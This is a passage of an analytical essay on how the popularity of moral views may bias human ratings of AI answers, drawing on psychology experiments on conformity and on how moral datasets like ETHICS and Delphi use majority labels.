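The before-and-after changes may slightly understate the effect. In each of the five studies, the two groups' personal moral ratings moved apart by 1.4 to 6.2 points out of 100, with the group that read "80%" ending up more favourable. This can happen without a rise in the "80%" group's ratings if ratings drift downward when people answer a second time. Personal moral ratings of harmful acts and preferences fell in both groups, which suggests such a drift. A drift that affects both groups equally doesn't change the gap between them, so the gap seems to be the better measure. By that measure, commonness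 slightly influenced people's own moral judgments.

Participants may also have remembered their first answer and wanted to appear consistent, which would hide some of the effect. But hearing the same question again right after reading a new figure could suggest to participants that they are supposed to change their answer.

The two groups differed much more in their ratings of what others think is moral, by 15.5 to 21.0 points. It is often sensible for people to revise their estimates of what others think in this way. If 16 out of 20 people in an office steal lunches, they probably don't think it is very wrong. Deutchman and colleagues add that people seem to overestimate how easily others' moral views can be swayed.

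The difference matters for AI ratings because instructions don't always make clear whose view raters should give. "Is this answer morally right?" calls for the rater's own view, while "Would people find this answer acceptable?" calls for a guess about others, to which popularity is relevant. On a seven-point scale like the one the InstructGPT contractors used, a gap of 2 points out of 100 would be about 0.1, and a gap of 16 would be about 1. Ratings of AI answers may not behave like ratings of stolen lunches, but if they did, a small change in the question could turn a negligible effect of popularity into a large one.

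For personal moral views, the gap between the "80%" and "20%" groups was about 3 points larger for unfair acts than for harmful ones, and about 3 points larger again for breaches of convention. Beliefs about general approval also shifted less for harmful acts than for unfair ones, but beliefs about what others think is moral shifted about equally for both.

One explanation is that people learn early that hurting others is wrong, and keep believing it whatever others do. Another is that in cases of fairness and convention, the number of people doing something can change its effects. If 80% of a class cheat on a test and the teacher grades students against one another, the honest students lose out, and cheating starts to look like self-defence. If most people in a library are already talking, one more voice disturbs fewer readers. But stealing a colleague's lunch leaves them hungry no matter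 how common such theft is. Some of the larger shift in fairness judgments may therefore be a reasonable response to the circumstances rather than a conflation of popularity with morality.

A tester who measures how much popularity influences ratings of one kind of AI answer should not assume that the influence is the same for other kinds. It may be stronger for answers about how to split a bill or whether to jump a queue than for answers about cruelty.

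### One person ten times, or ten people once

A rater may think a view is common because they hear it often, even if only a few people hold it. Endress and Ahmed (2022), in *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences*, separated how often an act occurs from how many people do it. Their 144 participants read about Noah, a traveller who spends ten days in each of several imaginary cities. In one version of a story, he sees the same woman wearing sunglasses at the bus stop every day. In the other, he sees a different woman wearing sunglasses there each day. The act occurs ten times in both versions, but only the second suggests a local habit. The study used 24 such stories, covering good, neutral and bad acts.

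Participants thought the act was more widespread when different people did it than when a single person did. They gave a positive answer about how likely the city's people were to do it 71% of the time in the first case and 45% in the second. They said the locals would find the act morally acceptable 72% of the time, compared with 62%, and they found it acceptable themselves 64% of the time, compared with 61%. As in the experiments with 20% and 80%, the information changed people's beliefs about others more than it changed their own moral views.

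The researchers explain the first of these results with a model of an ideal observer. The observer assumes that people behave consistently, so seeing the same woman in sunglasses for a tenth time teaches nothing new about the city. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of the act in a group where it is typical, $\beta$ its lower probability in a group where it is not, $\epsilon$ the proportion of people who are exceptions, and $T$ the number of different people whom the observer sees doing it. The evidence that the act is typical, compared with the evidence that it is not, is

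$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{\left((1-\epsilon)\frac{\beta}{\alpha} + \epsilon\right)^{T}}.$$

If $\beta$ is half of $\alpha$ and 10% of people are exceptions, the evidence from one woman favours "typical" by about 1.8 to 1, and the evidence from ten different women favours it by about 395 to 1. The calculation treats each woman as separate evidence, so it would overstate the combined evidence if they were copying one another. It supports a sound inference about what is typical in the city, but it does not imply that a typical act is good, and taking that further step would conflate the two.

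The effect on participants' own moral views was clearest for neutral acts. Seeing different people do a neutral act multiplied the odds of finding it acceptable by about 1.7, which would raise a 75% chance of acceptance to 84%. Endress and Ahmed found no significant effect for good or bad acts, but participants accepted 96% of good acts and only 13% of bad ones, which left less room for change. The difference between neutral acts and the others was statistically significant in an earlier pilot but not in the main experiment.

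An AI system can express the same view to a rater in hundreds of answers. These results suggest that the repetition would do little to make the view seem widespread if raters think of the system as one speaker, but it might do more if they think of the system as summing up what many people have written. We can't tell from Noah's stories which way raters think of it.

### Odd people and disgusting people

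An unpopular answer may also get a low moral score because it seems strange. Strangeness and rarity usually go together, but some rare acts, such as learning to repair violins, don't seem strange. Researchers face a similar difficulty with stories about purity violations. *Moral and Affective Film Set (MAAFS)* tries to address the objection that these violations are often weird as well as immoral.

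Laurent and Li (2024), in *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral*, ran four experiments on people with odd or disgusting habits. In the first, 275 participants read about a man who snacked on either chips or dead skin from his feet while watching television. He then either shoplifted or masturbated in the toilet stall of a shop. Participants rated his character as more immoral if he ate skin (4.59 on a seven-point scale) than if he ate chips (3.72). They did not rate what he did in the shop as significantly more wrong or more deserving of punishment.

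This distinction is useful for AI ratings because a rater might think worse of the speaker without thinking worse of the answer. But eating dead skin is both odd and disgusting, so we can't tell from the comparison which of the two lowered the ratings of John's character. In an exploratory analysis that controlled for how disgusting participants found John, the skin-eating John scored as less immoral than the ordinary one. This is only weak evidence against oddity as the cause, because participants rated John's disgustingness and immorality in the same questionnaire, and the two ratings are probably too closely related to separate reliably.

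The experiment about eight-year-olds comes closer to separating how common behavior is from how moral it seems. One child had typical habits that seemed disgusting, and the other was unusual in loving vegetables and disliking sweets. Participants rated the typical but disgusting child as naughtier and more likely to misbehave than the unusual one. But adults approve of a child who loves vegetables, and comparing him with a disgusting child doesn't show how participants would rate him against an ordinary one. Laurent and Li did not preregister their experiments, meaning that they did not publicly commit to an analysis in advance.

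Oddity alone may still lower moral ratings. To find out, a tester could compare the moral ratings of two people with harmless habits, one odd and one ordinary, after checking that people find neither habit disgusting or admirable.

### Why people might use the shortcut

The shortcut of judging common acts to be moral may come from ordinary experience. Most of what we see others do in a day, such as queuing or paying for their shopping, is acceptable, and people tend to hide acts that others would condemn. So a child who concluded that whatever everyone does is probably fine would usually be right.

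Suppose that acceptable acts are three times as likely to be common as unacceptable ones. Learning that an act is common should then triple the odds that it is acceptable. Someone who was undecided, at 50%, should move to 75%, a rise of 25 percentage points. Someone who thought there was only a 2% chance that spreading a nasty rumour is acceptable should move to about 6%, a rise of about 4 points. This difference could explain why commonness seems to affect judgments of neutral acts more than judgments of clearly harmful ones, without assuming that people think about harm in a special way. It also suggests that popularity will most influence ratings of contested AI answers, where raters are least sure of their own view.

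Used this way, the shortcut roughly fills in missing information. A rater conflates popularity with morality when they already know who gains and who suffers, but still give the act a better score because many people do it. Andreas Olsson, who led the public goods research, told Karolinska Institutet that people confuse facts with values when they think common behaviour must be right.

The tendency to see common acts as more moral could come from experience or from evolution. *Why Do People (Not) Engage in Social Distancing?* describes an evolutionary theory in which moral judgment helps people choose sides in disputes. Being on the minority side could once have meant expulsion from the group or death, so people may have evolved to treat the behaviour of those around them as a guide to what is moral. On this theory, people's moral judgments should depend most on what their own group does.

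In *Sensitivity to Ingroup and Outgroup Norms*, Goldring and Heiphetz found that participants expected a fictional character to see an act as particularly moral if it was common in the character's own group. Whether it was common in another group made no difference. This finding concerns what people expect of someone else. When Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas looked at people's own moral judgments, information from another country did have an effect. Endress and Ahmed argue that a wish to conform is unlikely to explain their results, because Noah's cities were imaginary. They think people treat the number of actors as information, much as children learn a grammatical rule from hearing it applied to many different words.

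The explanations are compatible, since a person could rely on commonness for information in one setting and to avoid trouble in another. But they suggest different remedies. If raters use popularity to fill gaps in their knowledge, giving them more detail about an item's consequences should reduce popularity's influence. If they fear being in the minority, keeping their ratings anonymous might help more.

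### From common acts to unpopular opinions

One answer discussed earlier says that people are obliged to give a large part of their income to strangers in extreme poverty. Few people give that much, and few think they have to. The experiments on common acts bear mainly on how few people give. They don't settle whether a rater would mark the answer down because few people believe in the obligation. Experiments in which participants learn what others approve of are more relevant to that question.

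Unlike a stranger's act, such as wearing sunglasses at a bus stop, an opinion of this kind also implies that most people, probably including the rater, are behaving badly. A rater might give it a low score because they resent the accusation, even if they believed that most people agreed with it. Testers could look for this by comparing scores for unpopular opinions that condemn the rater's own conduct with scores for equally unpopular ones that condemn somebody else's.

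There is also the least evidence about unpopular views that are right. In the studies that used 20% and 80%, good acts received such high ratings that the researchers left them out of the pooled results. The two research groups that studied how rarity affects ratings of good acts reached opposite conclusions. The 20% and 80% studies also cannot show how ratings change below 20%, and people might react differently to an opinion held by one person in fifty than to one held by one in five.

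Raters of AI answers also seldom see a figure for how many people agree. They rely on their own estimate, which may be wrong. In the studies by Deutchman and colleagues, participants who had believed that an act was common lowered their personal moral rating more when they read that only 20% of people did it. The same figure can therefore surprise some raters more than others, so a tester who wants to measure its effect should ask raters for their own estimates before showing it.

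## Experiments that tell people what others approve of

Many psychologists would expect other people's approval to have little influence on moral ratings. Social domain theory, which developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel began to work out in the 1970s, holds that even young children treat moral rules as independent of what people agree on and what an authority permits. If so, learning that most people accept an answer might raise a rater's opinion of its tact but should not raise their opinion of its moral quality.

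### Turiel's test

Turiel was arguing against his teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought that children under about six understand "wrong" to mean little more than "likely to be punished". To show that children separate morality from convention earlier, Turiel needed a way to tell the two kinds of judgment apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes his test. An experimenter tells a child about a misdeed, such as pushing a schoolmate off a swing or wearing pyjamas to school, and asks whether it is wrong. The experimenter then asks whether it would still be wrong if the principal said there was no rule against it, and whether it would be wrong in another town or country. Other versions ask about agreement itself, with a question like "would it be all right if everyone accepted it?"

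Researchers class the child's judgment as moral if the child says the act is wrong everywhere, whatever the people in charge say, and as conventional if the child thinks it is wrong only where a rule forbids it. Many studies from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s gave the results Turiel predicted. Children typically said that hitting, stealing and destroying property would be wrong with or without a rule, and explained that these acts hurt someone. They typically said that chewing gum in class or calling a teacher by her first name would be fine if an authority changed the rule. Most children drew this distinction by age four.

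This is good evidence that people can tell a moral question from a question about what is accepted. But popularity could still influence moral ratings. Participants in Turiel's test answer yes or no, while raters of AI answers often use a scale. Someone might rate an assault 6.8 out of 7 for wrongness where everyone condemns it and 6.3 where everyone accepts it, and still truthfully answer that it would be wrong in both places. People may also be poor at predicting how they would react to a consensus they have only imagined.

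Testing the theory also risks circularity. If a judgment counts as moral only when agreement makes no difference to it, no experiment could find a moral judgment that depends on agreement. Researchers therefore have to identify moral cases in some other way, such as by whether someone gets hurt.

A judgment that passes the test may still be mistaken. The philosophers Turiel drew on wanted to separate moral judgments from other kinds, such as legal or aesthetic ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that some later authors wrote as if passing the test showed a judgment to be true. A slaveholder might have insisted that helping slaves escape was wrong whatever the law said. That mistaken judgment would still count as moral in Turiel's sense.

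### Changing the local consensus

Kimbrough and Thrasher (2025), in *Rethinking the moral–conventional divide*, measured directly how much consensus matters. Their two studies had 731 participants and used six stories, five of them about matters that psychologists usually class as moral. The act matched what local people approved of in some cases and went against it in others. Each participant saw both kinds of case, gave their own judgment, and guessed what other people would say.

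Participants' personal judgments moved toward the local consensus across the six stories. Even harmful acts became more acceptable when the community approved of them, although harm limited how far judgments moved. An authority's endorsement made almost no difference, which supports this part of Turiel's account. Participants gave more weight to consensus when the story took place in a distant time or an alien setting.

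Because the same people judged acts with and without local approval, some may have noticed what was changing and answered as they thought the researchers wanted. Part of the shift may also be reasonable. Suppose everyone in a village accepts that neighbours may pick fruit from one another's trees. A neighbour who takes a few plums does the tree's owner no wrong, because the owner has more or less agreed to it. In a village where people regard their fruit as private, the same act is petty theft. When the people who approve are also the people affected, their approval can amount to consent, which might explain some of the shift even for harmful acts. Consent could not explain a shift where the victim, such as an animal or a foreigner, had no part in the consensus.

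Similarly, the result for distant settings may arise because participants who know little about a place rely on its residents to know what an act means there and what it leads to. If raters of AI answers behave the same way, which these stories alone can't show, popularity would influence them most when an answer advises someone in a culture the raters don't know.

### Head counts from strangers

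An online experiment published in 2017 gave people much less information. About 300 participants in the United States read about a family that ate its dead pet dog, and another 290 read about passengers on a sinking lifeboat who sacrificed an injured, overweight passenger. Participants rated the act from 0 (completely acceptable) to 10 (completely condemnable). Some first read that 58 earlier participants (65 for the lifeboat) had condemned the act, others read that the same number had found it acceptable, and the rest read nothing about earlier participants.

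| Story | Others found it acceptable | No information | Others condemned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead pet dog | 5.80 | 6.26 | 7.09 |
| Lifeboat | 4.82 | 5.43 | 6.08 |

The two informed groups differed by about 1.3 points, a statistically significant gap for both stories, but neither group differed significantly from the uninformed one. On a scale of 0 to 100 the gap would be about 13 points, compared with at most 6.2 when Deutchman and colleagues told people how many others did an act. Learning what others approve of may therefore influence moral ratings more than learning what others do. The comparison is rough, though, because only Deutchman and colleagues asked the same people twice, and the dog and lifeboat stories are designed to make people feel torn.

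The participants never learned how many people had taken the earlier survey, so they couldn't tell whether 58 people were nearly all of them or a small minority. Both messages were true. A careful participant might have given the number little weight, but it was also natural to assume that the researchers were reporting the usual answer.

In a second experiment, with about 1,000 people, the message included an argument. The emotional version of the lifeboat message called the passengers barbaric murderers, and the reasoned version said they had no right to choose who should die. With a reasoned argument, ratings moved toward the reported opinion by 1.09 points for the dog and 0.86 for the lifeboat, compared with only 0.27 and 0.08 with an emotional argument.

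In the first experiment, the number alone had moved ratings by about 0.6 points on average. This comparison is also rough because the samples were separate, but the emotional outburst seems to have cancelled most of the number's influence. Perhaps participants took the outburst as a sign that the earlier participants had not thought very hard. The larger shift with reasoned arguments is harder to attribute to popularity, because a good argument can persuade people no matter how many others endorse it.

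### Groups in a room and in virtual reality

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given an obviously wrong answer. Many participants repeated the wrong answer, although they could see the right one. Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024), in *Moral conformity in a digital world*, adapted this method to judgments of character. At home, 103 students at a Polish university read 20 short descriptions of someone's behaviour, such as a woman spanking her child with a spatula for getting bad grades, and marked each person as mainly good or mainly bad. About two weeks later they answered the same questions aloud in a laboratory, after three actors who always contradicted the student's original answer.

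On average, students changed 43% of their answers to match the group. This figure probably overstates the group's influence, because the researchers had chosen only moderately wrong behaviour, and people often answer such questions differently the second time. If 20% of answers would have changed without any pressure, the group changed about 29% of the rest, since $0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.29 \approx 0.43$. The paper's statistical test doesn't establish how much influence the group had. For each description, it compares how many students switched from "good" to "bad" with how many switched the other way. Those numbers can differ without any influence from the group, for example if most students started with "good".

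Students yielded less often about people who had hurt someone (32%) than about people who had been unfair (52%) or disloyal (48%). That agrees with Kimbrough and Thrasher's finding that harm limits the effect of consensus. But students also yielded only 36% of the time about breaches of social norms, where social domain theory would lead us to expect the most yielding. One description lowered this average considerably, since only 7 of the 103 students changed their answer about it. The other three averaged about 46%. Bocian and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people conformed more about social norms and decency than about moral norms.

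In a second study, 138 British students wore virtual-reality headsets and sat at a table with three avatars. Students who were told that other people controlled the avatars changed 30% of their answers, and those who were told that AI did changed 26%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. We also can't tell whether the headsets made people conform less than in the Polish laboratory, because these students came from a different country and answered by pressing a button.

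Another group experiment, published in 2019, used moral questions on which nearly everyone agrees. Participants still often gave the nonstandard answer when the rest of their group did. Even counting participants who suspected a trick, they gave it on 36% of those trials and 5% of the others. Participants conformed more on the less clear-cut questions. Afterwards, they generally agreed in private with their public answers and reinterpreted general values to fit them.

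This private agreement distinguishes them from Asch's participants, who mostly went along in public while disagreeing in private. It may have arisen because the group persuaded people before they answered. Or people may have given in first and then talked themselves into the answer, to avoid feeling that they had said something they didn't believe.

### The same act, legal and illegal

A law is another sign of what a society approves of. *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) summarises four experiments that its author and two colleagues ran with 1,053 participants in Canada. Participants read descriptions of ten acts, such as burning a national flag, hunting deer or abandoning a shopping cart, set in fictitious countries. The descriptions called the same act either illegal or "not illegal". In all four experiments, participants rated an act as more wrong,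 and the person who did it as less moral, when the description called the act illegal.

Two of the experiments tested obvious explanations for this effect. Participants judged illegal acts more harshly even when the person had broken the law unintentionally, so the effect is not only a dislike of deliberate defiance. It also persisted when the laws came from a totalitarian government in which citizens had no say, so it is not only respect for laws that citizens have chosen. In three of the four experiments, legality mattered more to participants who regarded respect for authority as a virtue. An earlier report on the project, *Between Law and Conscience*, proposes that people use legality as a quick cue when making moral judgments.

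The fourth experiment, with 321 people, also varied whether local residents considered the act acceptable. Participants judged acts more harshly when residents disapproved, so approval had an effect separate from that of legality. Legality mattered most when the law matched residents' views, and its effect was not significant when the two conflicted.

These effects could arise without people conflating popularity with morality, since many people think there is some duty to obey the law, and a law can change who gets hurt, as traffic laws do. But *The influence of the legislative and judicial branches* found in experiments that legal permission makes dubious conduct seem more moral by changing what people believe is socially accepted, and that this influence weakens when the legislature and courts disagree. The totalitarian result fits this explanation less well, because a dictator's laws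 are weak evidence of what citizens think, though participants may have assumed that even such laws roughly match local opinion.

Kimbrough and Thrasher found that an authority's endorsement had a negligible effect, which looks inconsistent with the legality experiments. The results may differ because a law seems more like a society's settled view than one official's permission does.

A low rating of an AI answer is therefore hard to interpret when the answer recommends something both unpopular and illegal. If an answer approves of helping a dying friend end her life in a country that forbids it, a low score may reflect the law as much as the number of people who disagree.

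### Agreement and whether a question has one answer

Popularity can influence how people treat a moral view without changing whether they share it. Goodwin and Darley (2012), in *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others*, studied whether people regard moral beliefs as objectively true or as closer to preferences. People considered a belief more objective when they thought more people agreed with it, and this held after controlling for how strongly they agreed with it themselves. Experimentally raising the perceived agreement also raised perceived objectivity.

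Goodwin and Darley also found that people see beliefs about bad acts as more objective than beliefs about good ones. A rater may therefore treat "stealing is wrong" as a fact and "giving to charity is good" as an opinion, even if equally many people accept both. People who considered a belief objective were less open to disagreement about it and judged anyone who disagreed as less moral.

This suggests one way an unpopular answer could lose points even if its unpopularity changed nobody's mind. Two raters might both believe that eating meat is fine, but one thinks nearly everyone agrees and regards the matter as settled, while the other knows many vegetarians and regards it as open. Both would disagree with an answer that condemns eating meat, but the first is probably more likely to see it as a sign of bad judgment or bad character.

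People may treat agreement as a clue that a question has an objective answer. In *Signaling (in)tolerance*, Moss, Montealegre and colleagues propose instead that people take a stance on objectivity partly for their reputation. They can show commitment to people who agree with them by saying that only one side can be right, or tolerance to people who disagree by saying that both can be. When most people agree with them, more people will welcome a show of commitment.

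Their fourth study partly supports this. They asked 352 people to answer in the way that would make them look good to someone who shared their view on a moral issue and to someone who didn't, in either order. Participants were more likely to say that both sides could be right when they imagined an opponent. They cared more about appearing tolerant than appearing committed in 67% of cases with an opponent, compared with 21% with someone who agreed. But participants were told to impress someone, so the study shows that they know how to do it but doesn't show whether they do it unprompted.

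The fifth study tested that with 1,094 people. The researchers told some that a future participant who agreed with them would see and evaluate their answers, told others that the future participant would disagree, and told a control group nothing about being evaluated. The audience had no detectable effect on whether participants said both sides could be right ($p = 0.487$ for the comparison between the two audiences).

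Moss and colleagues suspect that the stakes were too low, since participants were anonymous and would never meet their evaluator. They add that participants in every group knew the researchers would read their answers, and that some may have avoided changing their stance because doing so would look like an attempt to please.

### Moral conviction and resistance to the group

People are more likely to resist a group when they hold an attitude with moral conviction, meaning they see it as grounded in their core moral beliefs. Researchers measure moral conviction by asking people how far their attitude to a given topic is grounded in those beliefs. The answers vary more than Turiel's examples might suggest. In one survey, people sorted 40 issues, including abortion and animal experiments, into moral and non-moral ones, and no issue was called moral by everyone.

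In several group experiments, people whose attitudes had a stronger moral basis were less likely to move toward a group that disagreed with them. Such attitudes also last longer when nobody challenges them. Researchers surveyed about 450 American students twice, two months apart, on their attitude to alcohol. Each one-point difference in the first answer predicted a difference of 0.83 points in the second among students with high moral conviction, and 0.67 points among those with low moral conviction. The pattern held across five studies and 19 topics, although in the alcohol study it was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for other features of the attitude, such as certainty and importance.

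People with strong convictions can still be swayed. Conviction seems to help people resist practical arguments more than moral ones, and some researchers have found no link between conviction and resistance to persuasion. In the 2019 group experiment, people also gave way on questions with near-unanimous answers, where we might expect conviction to be strong.

People with strong moral convictions also keep more distance from those who disagree, and show them more animosity. A rater with strong convictions may therefore be hard to sway with statistics about public opinion but still give very low scores to answers that express the opposite view, without confusing popularity with moral correctness.

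### Four explanations of low ratings for unpopular views

If a rater gives a view a lower moral score because it is unpopular, there are several possible explanations, and they lead to different predictions. The rater may be using an automatic shortcut, like the tendency to treat common acts as moral, or may reasonably infer that so many people are unlikely to be wrong. The rater may also fear disapproval for endorsing the view, or suspect that only a bad person would hold it.

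| Explanation | If nobody else will see the rating | If the majority judged carelessly | What loses points first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic shortcut | Effect remains | Effect remains | The view |
| Reasonable inference | Effect remains | Effect shrinks | The view |
| Fear of disapproval | Effect shrinks | Effect remains | The view, but only in public |
| Suspicion of the person | Effect remains | Effect may remain | The person who holds it |

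The 2019 group experiment is the best evidence that people conform because they fear disapproval. The participants presumably knew that nearly everyone outside the room held the standard view, so the opinion of a few strangers should have been weak evidence against it. Yet they often went along with the strangers.

Fear of disapproval explains the other results less well. Head counts changed the ratings of anonymous people online, who had nobody to please except perhaps the researchers. Students in virtual reality yielded about as often to AI as to people, though they had little obvious reason to fear the disapproval of software, unless people react to anything that resembles a group. The null result from Moss and colleagues also counts against fear. They told all participants that half would meet someone who agreed and half someone who disagreed, so that the audience revealed nothing about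 how popular a view was. Under those conditions, a disapproving audience had no detectable effect. But the study measured whether people thought both sides could be right, so it can't show how fear affects ratings of wrongness.

Raters of AI answers usually work alone, so they are unlikely to fear their peers. They may have more reason to worry about their employer. OpenAI chose the InstructGPT contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, and a rater who knows that might avoid endorsing a view the researchers would reject.

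Reasonable inference explains the results better. If people are making reasonable inferences, they should rely on others most when they are least sure themselves, and the 2019 experiment found more conformity on less clear-cut questions. This explanation also fits Kimbrough and Thrasher's result for distant settings, where participants know less. It can also explain why the number of earlier participants seemed to have less influence when they had emotional outbursts. Richardson et al. (2025) provide more general evidence from three experiments on how people reason about consensus. Participants realised that a group's opinion and the status of its members can lead people to say something other than what they privately think, and they trusted a public consensus more when they believed it reflected people's true beliefs.

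Some results suggest that people use a cruder, automatic shortcut. They responded to "58 people" without knowing how many had been asked, and to the laws of a government that ignored its citizens. But they may have reasonably assumed that the researchers mentioned these facts because they were relevant. A clearer test would hurry participants or occupy them with another task, since an automatic response should persist under those conditions better than an inference that takes some thought. For now, the evidence seems to favour inference for anonymous ratings of difficult questions, with fear adding to it when a group is present, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut that people override when they notice a good reason to.

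Suspicion of the person is the explanation with the least direct evidence, but there is a good reason to take it seriously. Suppose that 10% of people are callous, and that 18% of callous people hold a certain view, compared with 2% of everyone else. Then 3.6% of the population hold the view, and half of them are callous, so hearing someone express it should raise our estimate that they are callous from 10% to 50%. A view held by 90% of people can't have this effect, because even if every callous person held it, only about 11% of its holders would be callous. A rare view can therefore be a sign of bad character and still be correct, since the holders who aren't callous could have excellent reasons for it.

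Goodwin and Darley found that people think worse of the morals of those who reject an "objective" belief, which fits this explanation. So does Laurent and Li's experiment, in which a disgusting habit lowered ratings of a man's character without significantly changing how wrong people thought his acts were. The students in the Polish laboratory rated only people, so we can't tell from their answers whether the group changed their view of the behaviour or of the person. In the legality experiments, ratings of both the behaviour and the person fell, which suspicion of the person alone would not explain.

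When an AI wrote the answer, it is less clear whom the rater would suspect. A chatbot that defends a rare view may have been following the user's request, so its answer is weak evidence about anyone's character. Some raters may still react as they would to a person. A tester could check this by presenting the same unpopular answer as the work of a chatbot, a named individual or a student assigned a side in a debate, and comparing the moral scores. If suspicion of the speaker affects the scores, the student's answer should lose the fewest points.

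## How moral datasets turn majority votes into correct answers

To build a dataset of moral questions, researchers usually collect short cases, ask several people to judge each one, and record the majority's answer as correct. They often throw out the cases on which people disagreed. An AI system tested on such a dataset is therefore scored on whether it agrees with the majority.

### The ETHICS dataset

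*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about justice, virtue, duty, well-being and commonsense morality. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, wrote most of the cases. For the commonsense part, they described a narrator doing something clearly wrong, and then the same narrator doing something that wasn't. Other workers relabelled the cases, and the researchers dropped those with low agreement. In the justice, duty and commonsense parts, they kept a case only if at least four of five workers agreed.

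The researchers define commonsense morality as the principles that most people intuitively accept, so the majority is right by definition in that part of the dataset. In some other parts, workers answered about people in general rather than giving their own view. To label claims about what someone deserves, workers judged whether an impartial observer could see why an ordinary person would make the claim. To compare how pleasant two situations are, they took the perspective of a typical person from the United States. These labels record what workers believe about other people, and popularity seems to influence those beliefs more than it influences workers' own moral views.

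Hendrycks and colleagues said openly that they wanted to test whether a model could predict widely shared judgments, and they avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. This is a reasonable test, since a system that doesn't know it is normally wrong to break into a building is not ready to give advice. But they also call the labels "ground truth". Annotators in India matched 93.9% of the commonsense labels, which the researchers took as a sign of some disagreement between cultures. The true disagreement is probably larger, because the researchers had already removed the cases that English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain disagreed about.

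The models they tested, BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and GPT-3, are now several generations old. RoBERTa-large matched 90.4% of the commonsense labels but only 63.4% on a harder test designed to exclude cases a model could solve from superficial cues.

The rule that four of five must agree is less strict than it sounds. If a share $q$ of people hold the majority view and the five workers are a random sample, the probability that a case survives is

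$$P(\text{kept}) = q^5 + 5q^4(1-q) + (1-q)^5 + 5(1-q)^4q.$$

The last two terms cover the cases in which four or five workers happen to hold the minority view, making it the "correct" answer.

| People who hold the majority view | Chance that the case is kept | Chance that a kept case has the minority's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | under 0.1% |
| 75% | 65% | 2% |
| 60% | 42% | 21% |

More than half of the closely divided cases disappear from the dataset. The rest look almost as settled as "stealing is wrong", and about a fifth of those with a 60–40 split have the less popular answer as their label. Hendrycks and colleagues were much stricter with the longer commonsense cases, which they took from an online forum and kept only if they had at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. A case that divided people 60–40 would almost never pass.

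### Delphi

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of label to train Delphi, a system that anyone could query. They trained it on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations compiled from crowdsourced data. A user types in a situation and Delphi returns a short verdict. It labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It also labels throwing a metal ball dangerous and throwing a meatball rude, so its verdicts cover safety and manners as well as morality.

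Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi gave the correct judgment for 92.8% of new examples, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. They counted a judgment as correct if it matched the crowdsourced one, so these scores measure how well each model predicted crowdsourced judgments, not whether those judgments were right.

One objection is that a person who asks about their own situation and reads "It's wrong" will probably take this as a moral verdict rather than a forecast of what people would say. The public sent Delphi's online demonstration more than four million queries. Another is that crowd judgments contradict one another, so combining them may produce a set of verdicts that no single person would defend. Jiang and colleagues discuss whether generating moral judgments reinforces them as norms and whether contradictory opinions can yield a consistent way of deciding.

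Delphi's developers defend it as descriptive, meaning that it models the judgments people actually make. They also call it a first step in a method from the philosopher John Rawls. On their account, Rawls first proposed looking for patterns in many people's moral opinions, and later added constraints from a theory of justice. Someone using the full method, known as reflective equilibrium, sometimes changes the theory to fit common opinion and sometimes rejects a widely held belief because it is unjust.

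This seems a fair description of Delphi, but accepting it means accepting much of the objection. Delphi carries out only the first half of Rawls's method and omits the half that could overrule a popular belief.

### What happens when disputed cases disappear

When a dataset labels whatever the majority believes as correct, it can't record a view as popular but wrong, or as unpopular but right. Such views may still be in the dataset under the opposite label, so a system that agrees with Peter Singer about eating meat would probably lose a point.

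Suppose the majority is right, by some independent standard, about 900 of 1,000 views and wrong about the other 100. If the majority's judgments are the answer key, a system that only predicts majority opinion scores 100%, while a system that is right about all 1,000 scores 90%.

Now suppose the researchers drop the 200 most disputed views, and that these include 70 of the majority's 100 mistakes. This is plausible if a wide margin is at least some evidence of being right, as the Condorcet argument implies. Of the remaining 800 labels, 770 are correct, so the better system scores about 96%. Dropping the disputed views makes the labels more accurate, but it also removes most of the cases that could distinguish the two systems. The better system still comes second, by a margin small enough to be mistaken for noise.

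Researchers can keep the disputed cases and use them separately. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 cases that had split the forum's users, and checked whether models were less confident about these than about clear ones. Given a random pair of one disputed and one clear case, a model that guessed would be less confident about the disputed case 50% of the time. The three models were less confident about it between 56% and 69% of the time. Training on cases with near-universal agreement had taught them little about where people disagree.

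*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) also separates clear cases from deliberately ambiguous ones. Three annotators, from a group of about 100 mostly in the United States, judged whether each action broke various rules. All three agreed on 83% of these judgments for the clear cases and 70% for the ambiguous ones. The annotators could answer "Unsure" but were instructed to choose definite answers as much as possible, so they may have been less certain than the labels suggest. At least two of the three agreed 94% of the time even on the ambiguous cases, but this means little because two of three people will nearly always agree when most answers are yes or no.

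### Verdicts from "Am I the Asshole"

The longer ETHICS cases come from a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole". People describe a conflict, such as refusing to pay for a brother's graduate school, and ask whether they behaved badly. Other users reply with a verdict and usually a reason. This gives researchers real dilemmas and far more judgments per case than they could afford to buy.

The verdicts have several weaknesses as moral labels. Users hear only one side of the story, and they can read earlier replies before writing their own, so their votes are not independent. They also judge whether someone was an "asshole", which can mean rude as well as wrong.

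In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier studies usually reduced each discussion to one label, taken from the majority or the most upvoted comment. Their own study kept the full distribution of opinions. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) later published a revised version with the same main results.

They started with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. Because models may have seen the forum in training, they had GPT-4o mini rewrite each post, and kept only the 7.2% that it no longer recognised as coming from there. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts. They then asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human verdicts, and measured the gap

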